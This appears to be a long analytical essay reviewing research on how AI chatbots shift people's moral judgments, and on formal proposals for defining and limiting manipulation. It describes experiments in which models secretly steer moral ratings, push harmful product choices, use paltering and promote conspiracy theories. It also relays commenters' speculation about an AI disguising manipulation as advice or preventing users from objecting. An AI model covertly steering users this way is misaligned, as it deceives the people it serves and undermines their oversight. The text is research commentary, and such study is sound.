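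In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. For the other four, they chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again after the chat, and 47 of them rated all eight once more about two weeks later.

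The chatbot's instructions depended on the participant's first rating. If that rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it by bringing up mitigating factors, such as the pressure the person was under or the chance of putting things right. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it by emphasising foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the duties of the person's role. It had to make these points mainly through questions and comparisons, sound neutral, and never reveal which way it was pushing.

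The average rating for acts that participants had rated low rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Only 26 people contributed to these figures, because the others had rated nothing low enough. The average for acts that participants had rated high fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then 6.8. The average for acts they had not discussed barely changed. People condemned the discussed acts somewhat more or less strongly, but their verdicts did not reverse like those in Schelling's classroom.

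The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift by separately examining undiscussed acts with high first ratings. Those ratings did not change significantly during the session, so drift probably doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, though, they fell significantly, while ratings of the discussed acts stayed about the same. The gap between the two must therefore have narrowed, even though the researchers describe the effect as strengthening.

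The chatbot had less influence on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer. Their punishment ratings shifted slightly right after the conversations, but the shift had disappeared two weeks later. When the chatbot had argued for stricter standards, ratings were significantly higher only at the follow-up. This is hard to interpret with so few participants.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues infer from this that the participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. The evidence is indirect, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like the person.

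Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested the broader question of whether a chatbot can change the principles people apply. They built one version of GPT-4o that reasoned from moral rules (the *deontological* chatbot) and another that reasoned from overall consequences (the *utilitarian* one). In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

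Causing harm would produce the better outcome overall in half of the dilemmas, but not in the other half. Comparing the two halves gives each person two scores. Suppose someone rejects the harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where it would not produce the better outcome, and in five of the ten where it would. Their utilitarian score is the difference between the two rates, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Their deontological score is the second rate divided by one minus the utilitarian score, 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.83. A person's deontological score can therefore rise without their utilitarian score falling.

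That is roughly what happened. Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle and left the other score about the same. Here is how far apart the two groups were, in standard deviations:

| | Straight after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological score | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian score | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Unlike this experiment, the second included a group that repeated the dilemmas without a chatbot. Among 274 Americans, those who talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on the deontological measure than people who worked alone, and 0.75 lower on the utilitarian one. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 and had no significant effect on deontological ones.

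These participants also rated 11 new policies that neither chatbot had mentioned, on subjects such as abortion, vaccination and gun ownership. Participants with higher deontological scores were less willing to vote for each policy. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the deontological chatbot made people more reluctant to endorse change, since voting for a new policy can feel like taking part in any wrong that results. But they randomly assigned people to chatbots, not to scores, so the evidence that scores affected votes is weaker than the evidence that the chatbot affected scores.

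If their explanation is right, the result also depends on whether a policy is presented as new or as already in place. Every policy in the survey was described as new. If the questions had been about repealing the same policies, the deontological chatbot might have made people more supportive of keeping them.

### Argument or framing?

In both of these experiments, participants answered the same question in the same words before and after the conversation, so *c(A, f)* changed while *f* did not. In a framing effect, the question changes and the person stays the same. The experiments are therefore closer to the models in which a system changes a person's cognitive state than to Schelling's tax question.

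The utilitarian and deontological chatbots gave people arguments, examples and replies to objections. Someone who changed their mind after such a discussion may have learned something or noticed a consequence they had missed, so the experiment doesn't show that they had no settled view beforehand.

It does show that two randomly assigned groups, who should have started with similar views, still held different views two weeks after hearing different arguments. That resembles the longer experiment that could help to distinguish latent from indeterminate preferences, in which people start from different frames and researchers see whether they converge. But nobody here heard the other chatbot's case, which is an essential step in that experiment. People with definite preferences might have converged once they had.

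Teng's chatbot is closer to framing because much of its method was selective emphasis. It chose what to emphasise based on the answer it was steering the participant toward, and would have raised the opposite considerations if the participant's first rating had been at the other end of the scale. But it could also introduce points the participant had never considered. To isolate the effect of emphasis, researchers would have to give everyone the same considerations and change only their order or prominence.

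Teng and colleagues picked acts that people in a pilot study had rated as moderately immoral, with average confidence between about 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9. Judgments that people hold more firmly might have been harder to move.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports a series of experiments that changed only how a conversation was described. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person. People argued less with the supposed chatbot and were persuaded more. Many thought there was little point in arguing because an AI has no real opinion to change.

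Exercise is hardly a moral question, but the same reluctance could matter for framing. People often object to a one-sided description by mentioning what it left out. If they object less when they think they are talking to an AI, they may be less likely to mention what the other frame would have emphasised.

### Evidence from money, health and politics

The larger studies of AI influence mostly concern decisions other than moral judgments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, from Google DeepMind, is among the biggest, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly argued for one side, and the rest read cards that favoured one side. In one AI group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other,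 they gave it the same kind of hidden goal but didn't tell it to use those tactics.

On public policy, the model changed more people's beliefs than the cards did, and got more of them to agree to sign a petition. Instructing the model to manipulate made no significant difference to these results, although it raised the share of replies containing manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views. The model did best on investments and worst on supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief.

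The cards were one-sided too, so the experiment compared a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading. This makes it a useful test of conversation, but it cannot show how much difference the one-sidedness made. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also did not measure moral verdicts as such.

In Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 233 people chose between products or between ways of coping with a personal problem. Each choice had one option that the researchers considered best and three that they considered harmful. Participants rated the options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. With an assistant that had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of the personal cases, compared with 13% for an assistant told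 to help them. In the purchasing cases, the figure was about 60% with a hidden incentive. (The paper gives both 28% and 36% for the helpful assistant there.)

Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics hardly changed these results, and a hidden goal was enough to produce them. This is the most relevant finding for the tax assistant, because its operators also gave it a goal and left the method open. But Sabour and colleagues could count harmful switches only because they had decided which option was best, and there may be no such standard when a verdict depends on framing and no fact settles it.

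The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of the institute's research, covering dozens of studies and over 80,000 participants. One of its main findings is that AI systems can be better than human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world-championship debaters across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. After coaching, the experts matched the AI's persuasiveness, but only when it had to write at human speed and in messages of human length. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI systems had the advantage because they supplied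 more information, faster.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers had similar results. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested 19 models on 707 political issues and fact-checked 466,769 of the models' claims. According to the Google DeepMind study, the replies in that work persuaded people mainly through the number of facts they contained, and tailoring them to the individual added little.

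Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, finds this encouraging because it suggests that evidence and argument change people's minds. That seems fair where the evidence favours one answer. It is less reassuring for the tax gap, where an assistant could supply plenty of accurate information about either burden. These findings also make it risky to apply the results to framing, because if information accounts for most of the persuasion, a system that changes only the wording might have a much smaller effect.

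### Changing only emphasis or position

Summaries are the most likely place to find AI systems framing an issue without arguing for a position, because a model that shortens an article has to choose what to keep. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) points out that models can alter, omit or add information when summarizing, in ways that could bias the reader. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared news summaries from 27 models with summaries written by people. The models' summaries often contained more framing (selective emphasis and omission), especially on science and public health. The study did not measure the effect on readers.

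In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants saw search results on one of four debated topics, either with no AI summary or with one that emphasised benefits or harms. Their attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved towards whichever side the summary took. The two kinds of summary were not equivalent frames, because a list of benefits and a list of harms contain different facts.

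The same study also varied where the summary appeared. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but did not have a stronger effect on intentions or support for policies. This is probably the closest any of these experiments comes to testing a frame on its own, because the summary's position could change while its content stayed the same. But people may have been more likely to read a summary at the top, or may have taken its position as a sign that it was reliable.

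None of these studies had an AI system put a moral question to people in two equivalent frames and compared their verdicts. There is good evidence that equivalent frames change moral verdicts when people write the questions, and it would be surprising if the effect disappeared when an AI wrote them. But that is an inference from two separate bodies of research, and neither shows how much more a system could change verdicts by choosing the frame for each person.

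### Why an accuracy rule works less well on frames

The obvious safeguard against a persuasive AI is to require it to tell the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this as part of a series of experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for it or against it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o:

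| Version | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Clearly false claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard safeguards | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard safeguards, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Instructing the model to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but barely affected its ability to debunk them. This was partly because the model didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these cases. When it did promote the theory, its effect was also smaller, at 64% of the standard version's.

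Both of these depend on the facts being against the theory. The researchers checked the theories and found that 91% were false. A model that had to be accurate could not use much of its most persuasive material, and what remained tended to count against the theory.

The tax assistant would lose nothing, because both of its descriptions of the law are accurate. It would also have no factual reason to reverse its position halfway through the conversation, because there is a real burden to describe in either frame.

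Even under the rule in the conspiracy study, the model could still use *paltering*, which means using true statements to mislead. It could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out their context. Costello and colleagues warn that this may be especially hard to detect, because a fact-checker who checks each claim will find nothing wrong. Selective emphasis may be all a system needs to change a frame-indeterminate verdict.

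Corrections also depend on having a false claim to rebut. After the version without safeguards had promoted a theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Someone trying to correct the tax assistant would have no false claim to rebut. They could only describe the law in the other frame, which might lead the voter to the other answer without making it any more the voter's own.

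A broader rule could cover the overall impression as well as each claim. Costello and colleagues distinguish the truth of individual claims from the truth of the conclusion they support, and some models' behaviour already seems to reflect this distinction. When they asked newer models to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 complied only 21% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88–97% of cases. In the tax case, such a rule could forbid the assistant to leave a voter with the impression that the law doesn't favour rich parents. The rule would be useful, but it could not determine which answer the voter should then give.

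### When the user supplies the frame

Framing can also influence a moral verdict through an AI system that has no goal. If a model's moral answers depend on wording, someone who asks it for advice may get an answer that reflects their own framing.

*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) gave three chatbots a version of the disease problem. All three chose one programme when the question described lives saved and the other when it described deaths, and they gave long but incorrect explanations for their choices. When the researchers tested Google's Bard again in August 2023, it answered consistently.

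Those chatbots are now outdated, and the disease problem is so well known that later models may have learned to recognise it. But researchers still treat the weakness as unsolved. *Framing Matters* (2026) studies how models' decisions change when the same facts are presented differently. It criticises earlier research for mixing framing up with persuasion or with changes to the facts, a difficulty that also affects most of the experiments on people.

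Suppose one of Schelling's students asks a chatbot whether the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich. A model sensitive to the frame says no and explains how hard the surcharge would be on a poor household. This looks like a second opinion, but the word "surcharge" may have produced both the student's view and the chatbot's. If another student asks about the reduction instead, the chatbot supports the opposite law just as persuasively.

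This differs from flattery because the student may not have expressed a view for the chatbot to agree with, and from the tax assistant case because this chatbot just uses the frame it receives. By most accounts that look at how an influence was chosen, it has not manipulated anyone. The student may still end up more confident in an answer that depends on how they happened to ask, and the experiments on moral conversations suggest that this change could last for weeks.

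### Do these effects appear outside experiments?

Sceptics accept most of the experimental results but doubt that they carry over to ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency now has access to superhuman persuasion, we should be able to see its effects, and that there is no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into real influence.

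These results may not carry over to ordinary use. Participants had agreed to take part, and several studies required them to keep talking for a minimum number of turns, whereas people outside a study can stop whenever they like. Changes in belief also don't always lead to action. In Costello's fourth experiment, models that made participants more inclined to believe a conspiracy theory had little effect on participants' willingness to post in support of it.

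There is some evidence on the other side. In one of the AI Security Institute's studies, AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. In its review, the institute also lists real attempts at influence, including extremist groups' use of AI for recruitment, but acknowledges that such examples don't show how well the attempts work.

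Tadepalli's argument seems strongest when applied to organised campaigns, which have to win an audience and would probably leave visible traces if they succeeded. It is weaker for an assistant that people consult by choice, because they have already decided to listen and there is no campaign for a researcher to look for. If millions of people asked the same assistant about a moral question and it used the same frame each time, the result might look like ordinary public opinion. If the assistant instead mostly repeated each user's own frame, the effects could largely cancel out across the population while still changing what individuals think.

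## Can manipulation be measured against a neutral baseline?

Teng and colleagues tested whether a chatbot had changed people's moral judgments by also recording judgments about acts it had not discussed. Anyone who wants to limit an AI system's influence needs a similar comparison. Carroll and colleagues point out that saying a system influenced a person requires answering "relative to what?" If designers had a baseline that favoured no verdict, they could measure how far a system had moved someone from it and forbid the system to move people too far.

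The tax question is a hard test for such a rule. Suppose the voter asks an assistant to help her decide whether the tax gap between childless people and parents should be larger for the rich. Her preference is frame-indeterminate. The assistant has to describe the law, and we assume that every description pulls her towards one answer or the other.

### Comparison with doing nothing

The simplest baseline is what the person would value if the system did nothing. Max Harms used it in "Formal Faux Corrigibility" (2024), where he tried to give a mathematical definition of an AI that empowers people and lets them correct it. Steven Byrnes (2026) recounts in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that Harms did not know how to separate manipulation from good counsel in a formula, so he penalised both as a stopgap.

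His formula multiplies the AI's score by

sim(*P*(*V* | *π*), *P*(*V* | *π*<sub>0</sub>)),

where *V* stands for the person's values, *π* for the AI's policy and *π*<sub>0</sub> for doing nothing. The term equals 1 if the person is just as likely to end up with any given values either way, and falls towards 0 as the two cases diverge. One suitable function is *e*^(−*D*), where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

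Suppose the voter's verdict counts as one of her values. Without the assistant, she would read about the tax in a newspaper and adopt whichever answer its wording suggested. The assistant's similarity score then depends on the newspaper:

| Chance that the newspaper says "surcharge" | Assistant always says "surcharge" | Assistant always says "reduction" | Assistant picks each word as often as the newspaper |
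|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

An assistant that always uses one word gets a score equal to the chance that the newspaper would have used it. In the first row, the assistant can avoid a penalty only by tossing a coin, and her answer would depend on the toss. In the second row, it does much better by saying "reduction", only because the newspaper usually does. This baseline favours whichever frame people already hear most, so it isn't neutral.

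Harms thought the penalty was too strict, because it would discourage an AI from even discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. The AI could still tell someone that a shop is closed, although this would change their plan to go there.

That seems a good answer about shops, but it makes the tax case harder. If the voter's terminal value is that the poor should do better, she holds it in both frames. An assistant could then steer her from one verdict to the other without changing her values, and the penalty would never apply. If the verdict is a terminal value, the penalty applies to any assistant that prefers one word more than the newspaper does. Someone has to decide which description fits her before the formula can give a result.

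A baseline without the AI still includes everyone else's influence. If a campaign group would have talked the voter into supporting the larger gap, an AI that helped her resist would move her away from the baseline and lose points. Harms suggested comparing the AI with a version of itself that freezes for only a minute or so. The baseline would then be roughly what she values now, and the AI could help protect those values. But a voter asking about the tax for the first time has no verdict yet for the AI to protect.

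Harms has since discarded his whole formula because of a fault in how it measured power. The comparison with inaction doesn't depend on that measure, and Carroll and colleagues also use a version of the comparison.

### How the person would have changed anyway

People's preferences change even without AI, so Carroll and colleagues compare whole histories of *θ*, the cognitive state behind a person's evaluations. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability of each possible sequence of these states if the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities.

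One objective that uses this baseline scores each step by the standards the person would have had by then without the system. This lets people's standards change over time. If a child would have come to love the piano anyway, the system can serve that later taste. But the system may still change the person. The man who longs to be a poet would have kept that ambition if left alone, so the system scores his life by it and pushes him to become a poet, even though he will hate that life.

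Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a stricter objective, which maximises the person's satisfaction at each step subject to

*P*(*θ*<sub>0</sub>, …, *θ*<sub>*H*−1</sub> | *π*) = *P*(*θ*<sub>0</sub>, …, *θ*<sub>*H*−1</sub> | *π*<sub>noop</sub>),

where *H* is the number of steps and *π*<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of doing nothing. The system can please the person in any way that leaves the evolution of their evaluations exactly as it would have been. This forbids turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it also stops a tutor or a therapy chatbot from doing its job. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only policy that is optimal under this constraint.

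For the tax question, the constraint replaces Harms's penalty with a prohibition. The assistant must leave each frame with exactly the chance it would have had otherwise, whether that chance came from careful journalism or a party's advertising. "Natural" here means only "without this system". Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the natural evolution may not be ideal, and that a system tied to it cannot help people improve beyond it.

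It is also unclear what counts as inaction once someone has asked an assistant a question. It could mean that the assistant stays silent, declines to answer, or never existed. Suppose the voter asks whether the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich. If the assistant stays silent, she keeps the surcharge frame she started with. If the assistant had never existed, she might not have thought about the tax, and so would have no verdict. Carroll and colleagues think that the assumption still helps in theoretical analysis, and that developers should be especially careful about influence where inaction is hard to define.

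### A veto for every version of the person

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that allows influence if every version of the person would accept the result. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if

*EU*<sub>θ</sub>(*π*) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(*π*<sub>noop</sub>) for every *θ* in Θ.

*EU*<sub>θ</sub> is the total score that the person in state *θ* would expect to give the policy, and Θ contains every state that some policy could bring about. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it could not improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

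Inaction always passes, because it can't be worse than itself. It can also be the only policy that passes, because a policy fails if any version of the person rates it worse than inaction. In his natural state, Bob rates any policy that ever shows him conspiracy theories as worse than inaction. The conspiracy theorist he could become would rate the same policy highly, but it still fails, so the system can only do nothing.

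The voter's two frames block each other in the same way. Suppose the assistant can get the law changed, and the existing law stays in force if it does nothing. Her earlier scores for the two laws then give these results:

| Existing law | Proposed law | Score in the surcharge frame | Score in the reduction frame | Does the change pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gap for everyone | Larger gap for the rich | Rises from 3 to 7 | Falls from 6 to 4 | No |
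| Larger gap for the rich | Same gap for everyone | Falls from 7 to 3 | Rises from 4 to 6 | No |

The rule protects whichever law already exists. A coin toss between the two laws would also fail the rule, because an even chance of each is worth 5 in both frames, and the existing law is worth more than 5 in one frame. The assistant could still make a change that the voter would welcome in both frames, such as a clearer tax form.

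The choice of who gets a veto can produce strange results. If a system could brainwash a patient into dreading a safe medicine, the brainwashed version of the patient could veto offering it. A more persuasive system can bring about more versions of a person, so it has to satisfy more of them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a wiser version of the patient gets no veto if no policy could bring it about.

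They also note that their model cannot directly represent a preference about being influenced. A voter who would accept either law but objects to an assistant steering her could not register that objection in it.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should reconsider whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable for a system designed to change people's tastes, but it would be drastic for an assistant that sometimes has to describe a tax. Kanwal and Tran object that following the rule would probably lead to inaction in many real situations. They conclude that designers have to say which changes in people's preferences are acceptable.

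### Limits on the amount of influence

Kanwal and Tran think it is natural for AI systems to influence preferences, so they would limit how much a system does so. They compare the preferences expected under the system's policy *π* with those expected under a reference policy *π*<sub>0</sub>:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E<sub>π</sub>[*θ*<sub>t</sub>], E<sub>π₀</sub>[*θ*<sub>t</sub>]).

Here, E[*θ*<sub>t</sub>] is the average preference state at time *t*, and *d* is the distance between the two averages. The system must then satisfy two limits:

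Σ<sub>t</sub> Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ*<sub>max</sub> at every *t*.

The budget *B* limits the total influence over a period, and *δ*<sub>max</sub> is meant to limit its speed. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a recommender system that shows ever shorter and more stimulating videos until its users lose interest in longer ones. Their limits would allow some change in taste but forbid a large or rapid one.

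As written, though, the second limit caps only the voter's distance from the reference at each step, so it allows sudden jumps. Suppose we measure her support for the larger gap from 0 to 10, the reference policy leaves her at 5, and *δ*<sub>max</sub> is 3. One system moves her straight to 8 and keeps her there for four steps, for a total distance of 12. Another takes her through 6, 7, 8 and 8, for a total of 9. With a budget of 12, both pass. Speed matters for framing, which can change a verdict immediately. To limit it, designers would have to compare each step with the one before.

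The formula also compares only averages. If an assistant tossed a coin to decide whether to move the voter to 0 or 10, her expected position would still be 5, so the assistant would appear to have no influence. Comparing the whole range of outcomes would reveal the influence.

Even with better measurement, designers would still have to choose a reference policy. If they choose an official leaflet, whoever writes it decides which frame the assistant can use. A leaflet that describes a reduction leaves the voter at 2, so an assistant that says "surcharge" breaks the limit by taking her to 8. If the leaflet describes a surcharge instead, she starts at 8, and the assistant breaks the limit by saying "reduction", which takes her to 2.

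Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. They think the right baseline depends on culture and context, and might be minimal intervention in one setting and a human tutor in another. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. In such cases, somebody has to judge whether the preferences deserve protection, because measuring distance from a baseline cannot settle that.

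Their model treats framing as largely a human responsibility. It separates the AI's actions from the "interaction structure", which designers and institutions control and which includes how the system presents information and frames options. This separation suits a survey with fixed wording better than an assistant that writes its own sentences. It could also hide some influence, because if designers impose the same frame on the system and on the reference policy, the frame's effect may appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out.

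The limits seem more useful for slow, repeated influence, such as that of a companion app someone uses for years. Even a somewhat arbitrary reference could reveal that a person was drifting steadily in one direction, but not whether the drift was bad.

### What the person would conclude after ideal reflection

The baseline could be what a person would eventually conclude alone, with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, which need not depend on the frames people meet today. A system would counsel the person if it moved them towards that conclusion and manipulate them if it moved them away. Under this test, an AI could teach philosophy, but exploiting a tired or hurried reader would count as manipulation.

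Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but has several doubts. A person who reflected forever might go mad, so someone would have to specify when to stop. It isn't clear how many people would arrive at true beliefs, or whether we would be happy with their conclusions. He also asks whether an AI with this aim would accept correction now, and he doesn't know how to train that aim into the kind of AI he studies.

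The tax case depends on whether the voter would reach the same conclusion on reflection from either frame. If she would, there is a fact about her that favours one answer, and the assistant could in principle help her find it. But if "surcharge" would lead her to one conclusion and "reduction" to the other, each frame moves her towards one of her ideal conclusions and away from the other, so using either word would count as both counsel and manipulation.

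A commenter on Byrnes's post describes, with low confidence, an idea from the Alignment Research Center that might avoid choosing between such paths. The AI would act only if the person's possible future selves, taken together, approved. Suppose various experiences would make someone care more about cats or more about dogs, and each has half the effect of the one before. If the AI could provide experiences in either direction equally well, the possible selves would be spread evenly around the person's present view, and their average would leave it unchanged. But if there is only one powerful experience, and it favours cats, the result depends on how much weight goes to the selves who never have it. Equal weights would move the person halfway to the view they would hold after the experience.

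Giving the voter's two frames equal weight may not be fair, because the result depends on how the frames are counted. A designer might list "surcharge", "penalty" and "reduction" as separate descriptions. If the first two lead the voter to support the larger gap, equal weights favour it by two to one, although the tax is the same.

### Informing without aiming at a verdict

Another proposal does not require a baseline verdict. The system gives people relevant information, which may change their minds, but does not choose that information for its effect on what they end up wanting. Under this rule, an assistant may say "surcharge" because readers find the word clearest, but not because it wins support.

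This approach handles the tax question better than the baselines do, because nobody needs to know what the voter would otherwise have thought. But her answer still depends on the frame. If "surcharge" happens to be the clearest word, she will support the larger gap, even though the assistant was indifferent to the result.

Byrnes finds the proposal attractive but rejects it. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover important truths and explain them to people, and he doubts that any system could explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understood. A good explainer notices where people are confused and looks for a better approach. That means optimising for what those people believe, and their beliefs affect what they want.

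One commenter would answer this objection by allowing some kinds of influence. An AI helping a company draft rules for its models could help people understand the considerations they ask about, without taking into account how their new beliefs would change the rules. If it expected a bad result, it would leave a note explaining why, instead of framing the discussion to produce a different one. The commenter accepts that these restrictions would make the AI less useful, but thinks explaining things on request would still help a great deal.

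In the tax case, the assistant could aim only for the voter to know what each household would pay. Each bill has a correct amount, so this goal doesn't favour either verdict. Understanding is harder to separate from persuasion if the assistant also tries to make her appreciate how heavy a surcharge would be for a poor family. She may need to understand that too, but the better the assistant explains it, the more it may influence her verdict.

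### Byrnes's case against a definition

After reviewing these and other proposals, Byrnes guesses that manipulation has no "True Name", meaning a robust, precise definition that developers could build into an AI's motivations. He adds that if there is one, it probably won't be useful for alignment.

In Byrnes's explanation, people ordinarily treat the will as a source of action that has no causes of its own. If a man lies to a colleague about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the action back to what he wanted, so we say he manipulated her. But everyone's desires have causes, including their biology and circumstances. Byrnes argues that the better a system can model someone, the less sense it makes to ask which choices really come from that person. He therefore doubts that the idea of manipulation would restrain a very capable system.

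Byrnes also thinks that people often express approval of an influence by calling it "counsel" and disapproval by calling it "manipulation". Authors write books about how to "influence" people, not how to "manipulate" them, although the techniques may be the same. He worries that an AI with a rule against manipulation and some other strong goal would use the labels in the same way. It could gradually shift people's standards towards its goal while classifying each step as helpful advice.

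In the tax case, for example, supporters of the larger gap could say the word "surcharge" drew attention to a neglected burden, and opponents could say it hid a tax break for the rich. Both would be right, and if no fact settles the verdict, neither side can appeal to a correct answer.

However, a word can express approval and still mark a real difference. Gorin's and Klenk's accounts focus on how the assistant selected its words. A supporter and an opponent of the law could examine the same tests and agree that the assistant would have said "reduction" if that had won more support. Any remaining disagreement about whether this was wrong would not be about the tax.

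One commenter defines deception without mentioning free will. One party deceives another when it communicates falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give the other false beliefs, and the other acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first party's preferences. This definition covers the man who lied about the button but not the tax assistant, because the voter has no false belief about the law.

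Another commenter guesses that a natural definition exists, assuming that a general intelligence works by dividing problems into parts. If the process working on one part could gain by overwriting the goals of the others, the system would never accomplish anything difficult, so it would need some way to prevent this. The commenter admits that the argument doesn't show how. Byrnes replies that people keep their larger goal in the background while working on a smaller one. That may explain how one mind stays coherent, but the voter has no settled view about the gap to keep in the background.

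Byrnes's conclusion is about a future AI with motivations loosely modelled on those of the human brain, and he declines to comment on language models. A definition of manipulation too weak to restrain a superintelligence could still help people judge whether a tax assistant is manipulative.

### Is a rough line good enough?

Some commenters agree that there is no sharp boundary but don't think designers need one. One suggests letting people decide what counts as manipulation. A user could tell an obedient AI not to influence them in any way they would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases for them to judge. The commenter thinks people would be satisfied with the result both beforehand and afterwards, even though it wouldn't be the best possible future by every standard.

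The same commenter imagines an AI that also wants a future full of pink ponies, and accepts that it might manipulate people a little to get one. A critic replies that such an AI could look for ways to persuade users that they wouldn't recognise as manipulation at the time, but would have objected to if they had seen the whole plan in advance. The first commenter answers that an honest AI would have to disclose that it intended to emphasise the ponies' attractions, and the user could then tell it to stop. The critic expects the AI to find a way to prevent the user from asking. They seem to disagree mainly about whether developers can make an AI that puts its instructions first, which is separate from how to define manipulation.

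Byrnes notes that people should judge an influence before it happens, because someone who had been brainwashed would be glad of it afterwards. Another commenter would ask whether a person now considers a process a legitimate way to change their opinions. Many people refuse heroin, even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust that change in themselves.

The voter could answer such a question without deciding what she thinks of the tax. She may have no definite view about the gap but clearly object to an assistant that chooses its wording to win her support. Her answer could still depend on how someone described the assistant, but it would be about the influence itself.

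Designers can ban extreme cases even without a sharp boundary, as Armstrong argued. One commenter points out that some cases are clear, and that people can consent to being changed, as they do in therapy. Another replies that quite a few people later feel their therapist or coach manipulated them. In the tax case, designers could set rules that don't require a neutral frame. They could forbid an assistant to choose frames based on each voter's predicted answer, require it to give her the other description if she asks, and avoid rewarding it for the verdict she reaches.

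Bans on extreme conduct would do less about small influences that accumulate. If an assistant gradually changed what people regarded as acceptable, the views of those deciding what counts as extreme would change too. A limit on total influence, like Kanwal and Tran's, could help detect this if designers used answers people gave before the system's release as the reference. People would still have to decide whether the change was an improvement.

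Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count. That is a fair point about help in general, but a widely used assistant that always describes the child tax as a surcharge could influence millions of people, whereas a friend with the same habit influences only a few.

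## Would showing people several framings solve the problem?

If no wording is neutral, the assistant could show the voter more than one. It could describe the child tax both as a surcharge on the childless and as a reduction for parents, and count a verdict as hers only if she gives it both times. This would avoid the need for a neutral framing, but someone would still have to choose which framings to show and decide what happens when her answers conflict.

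### Options that lose in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, developed a rule of this kind for economists who want to judge what is good for people by what they choose. On their definition, a person *unambiguously* chooses *x* over *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. In symbols,

*x* P\* *y* if *y* ∉ *C*(*X*, *d*) for every (*X*, *d*) in *G* that offers both *x* and *y*.

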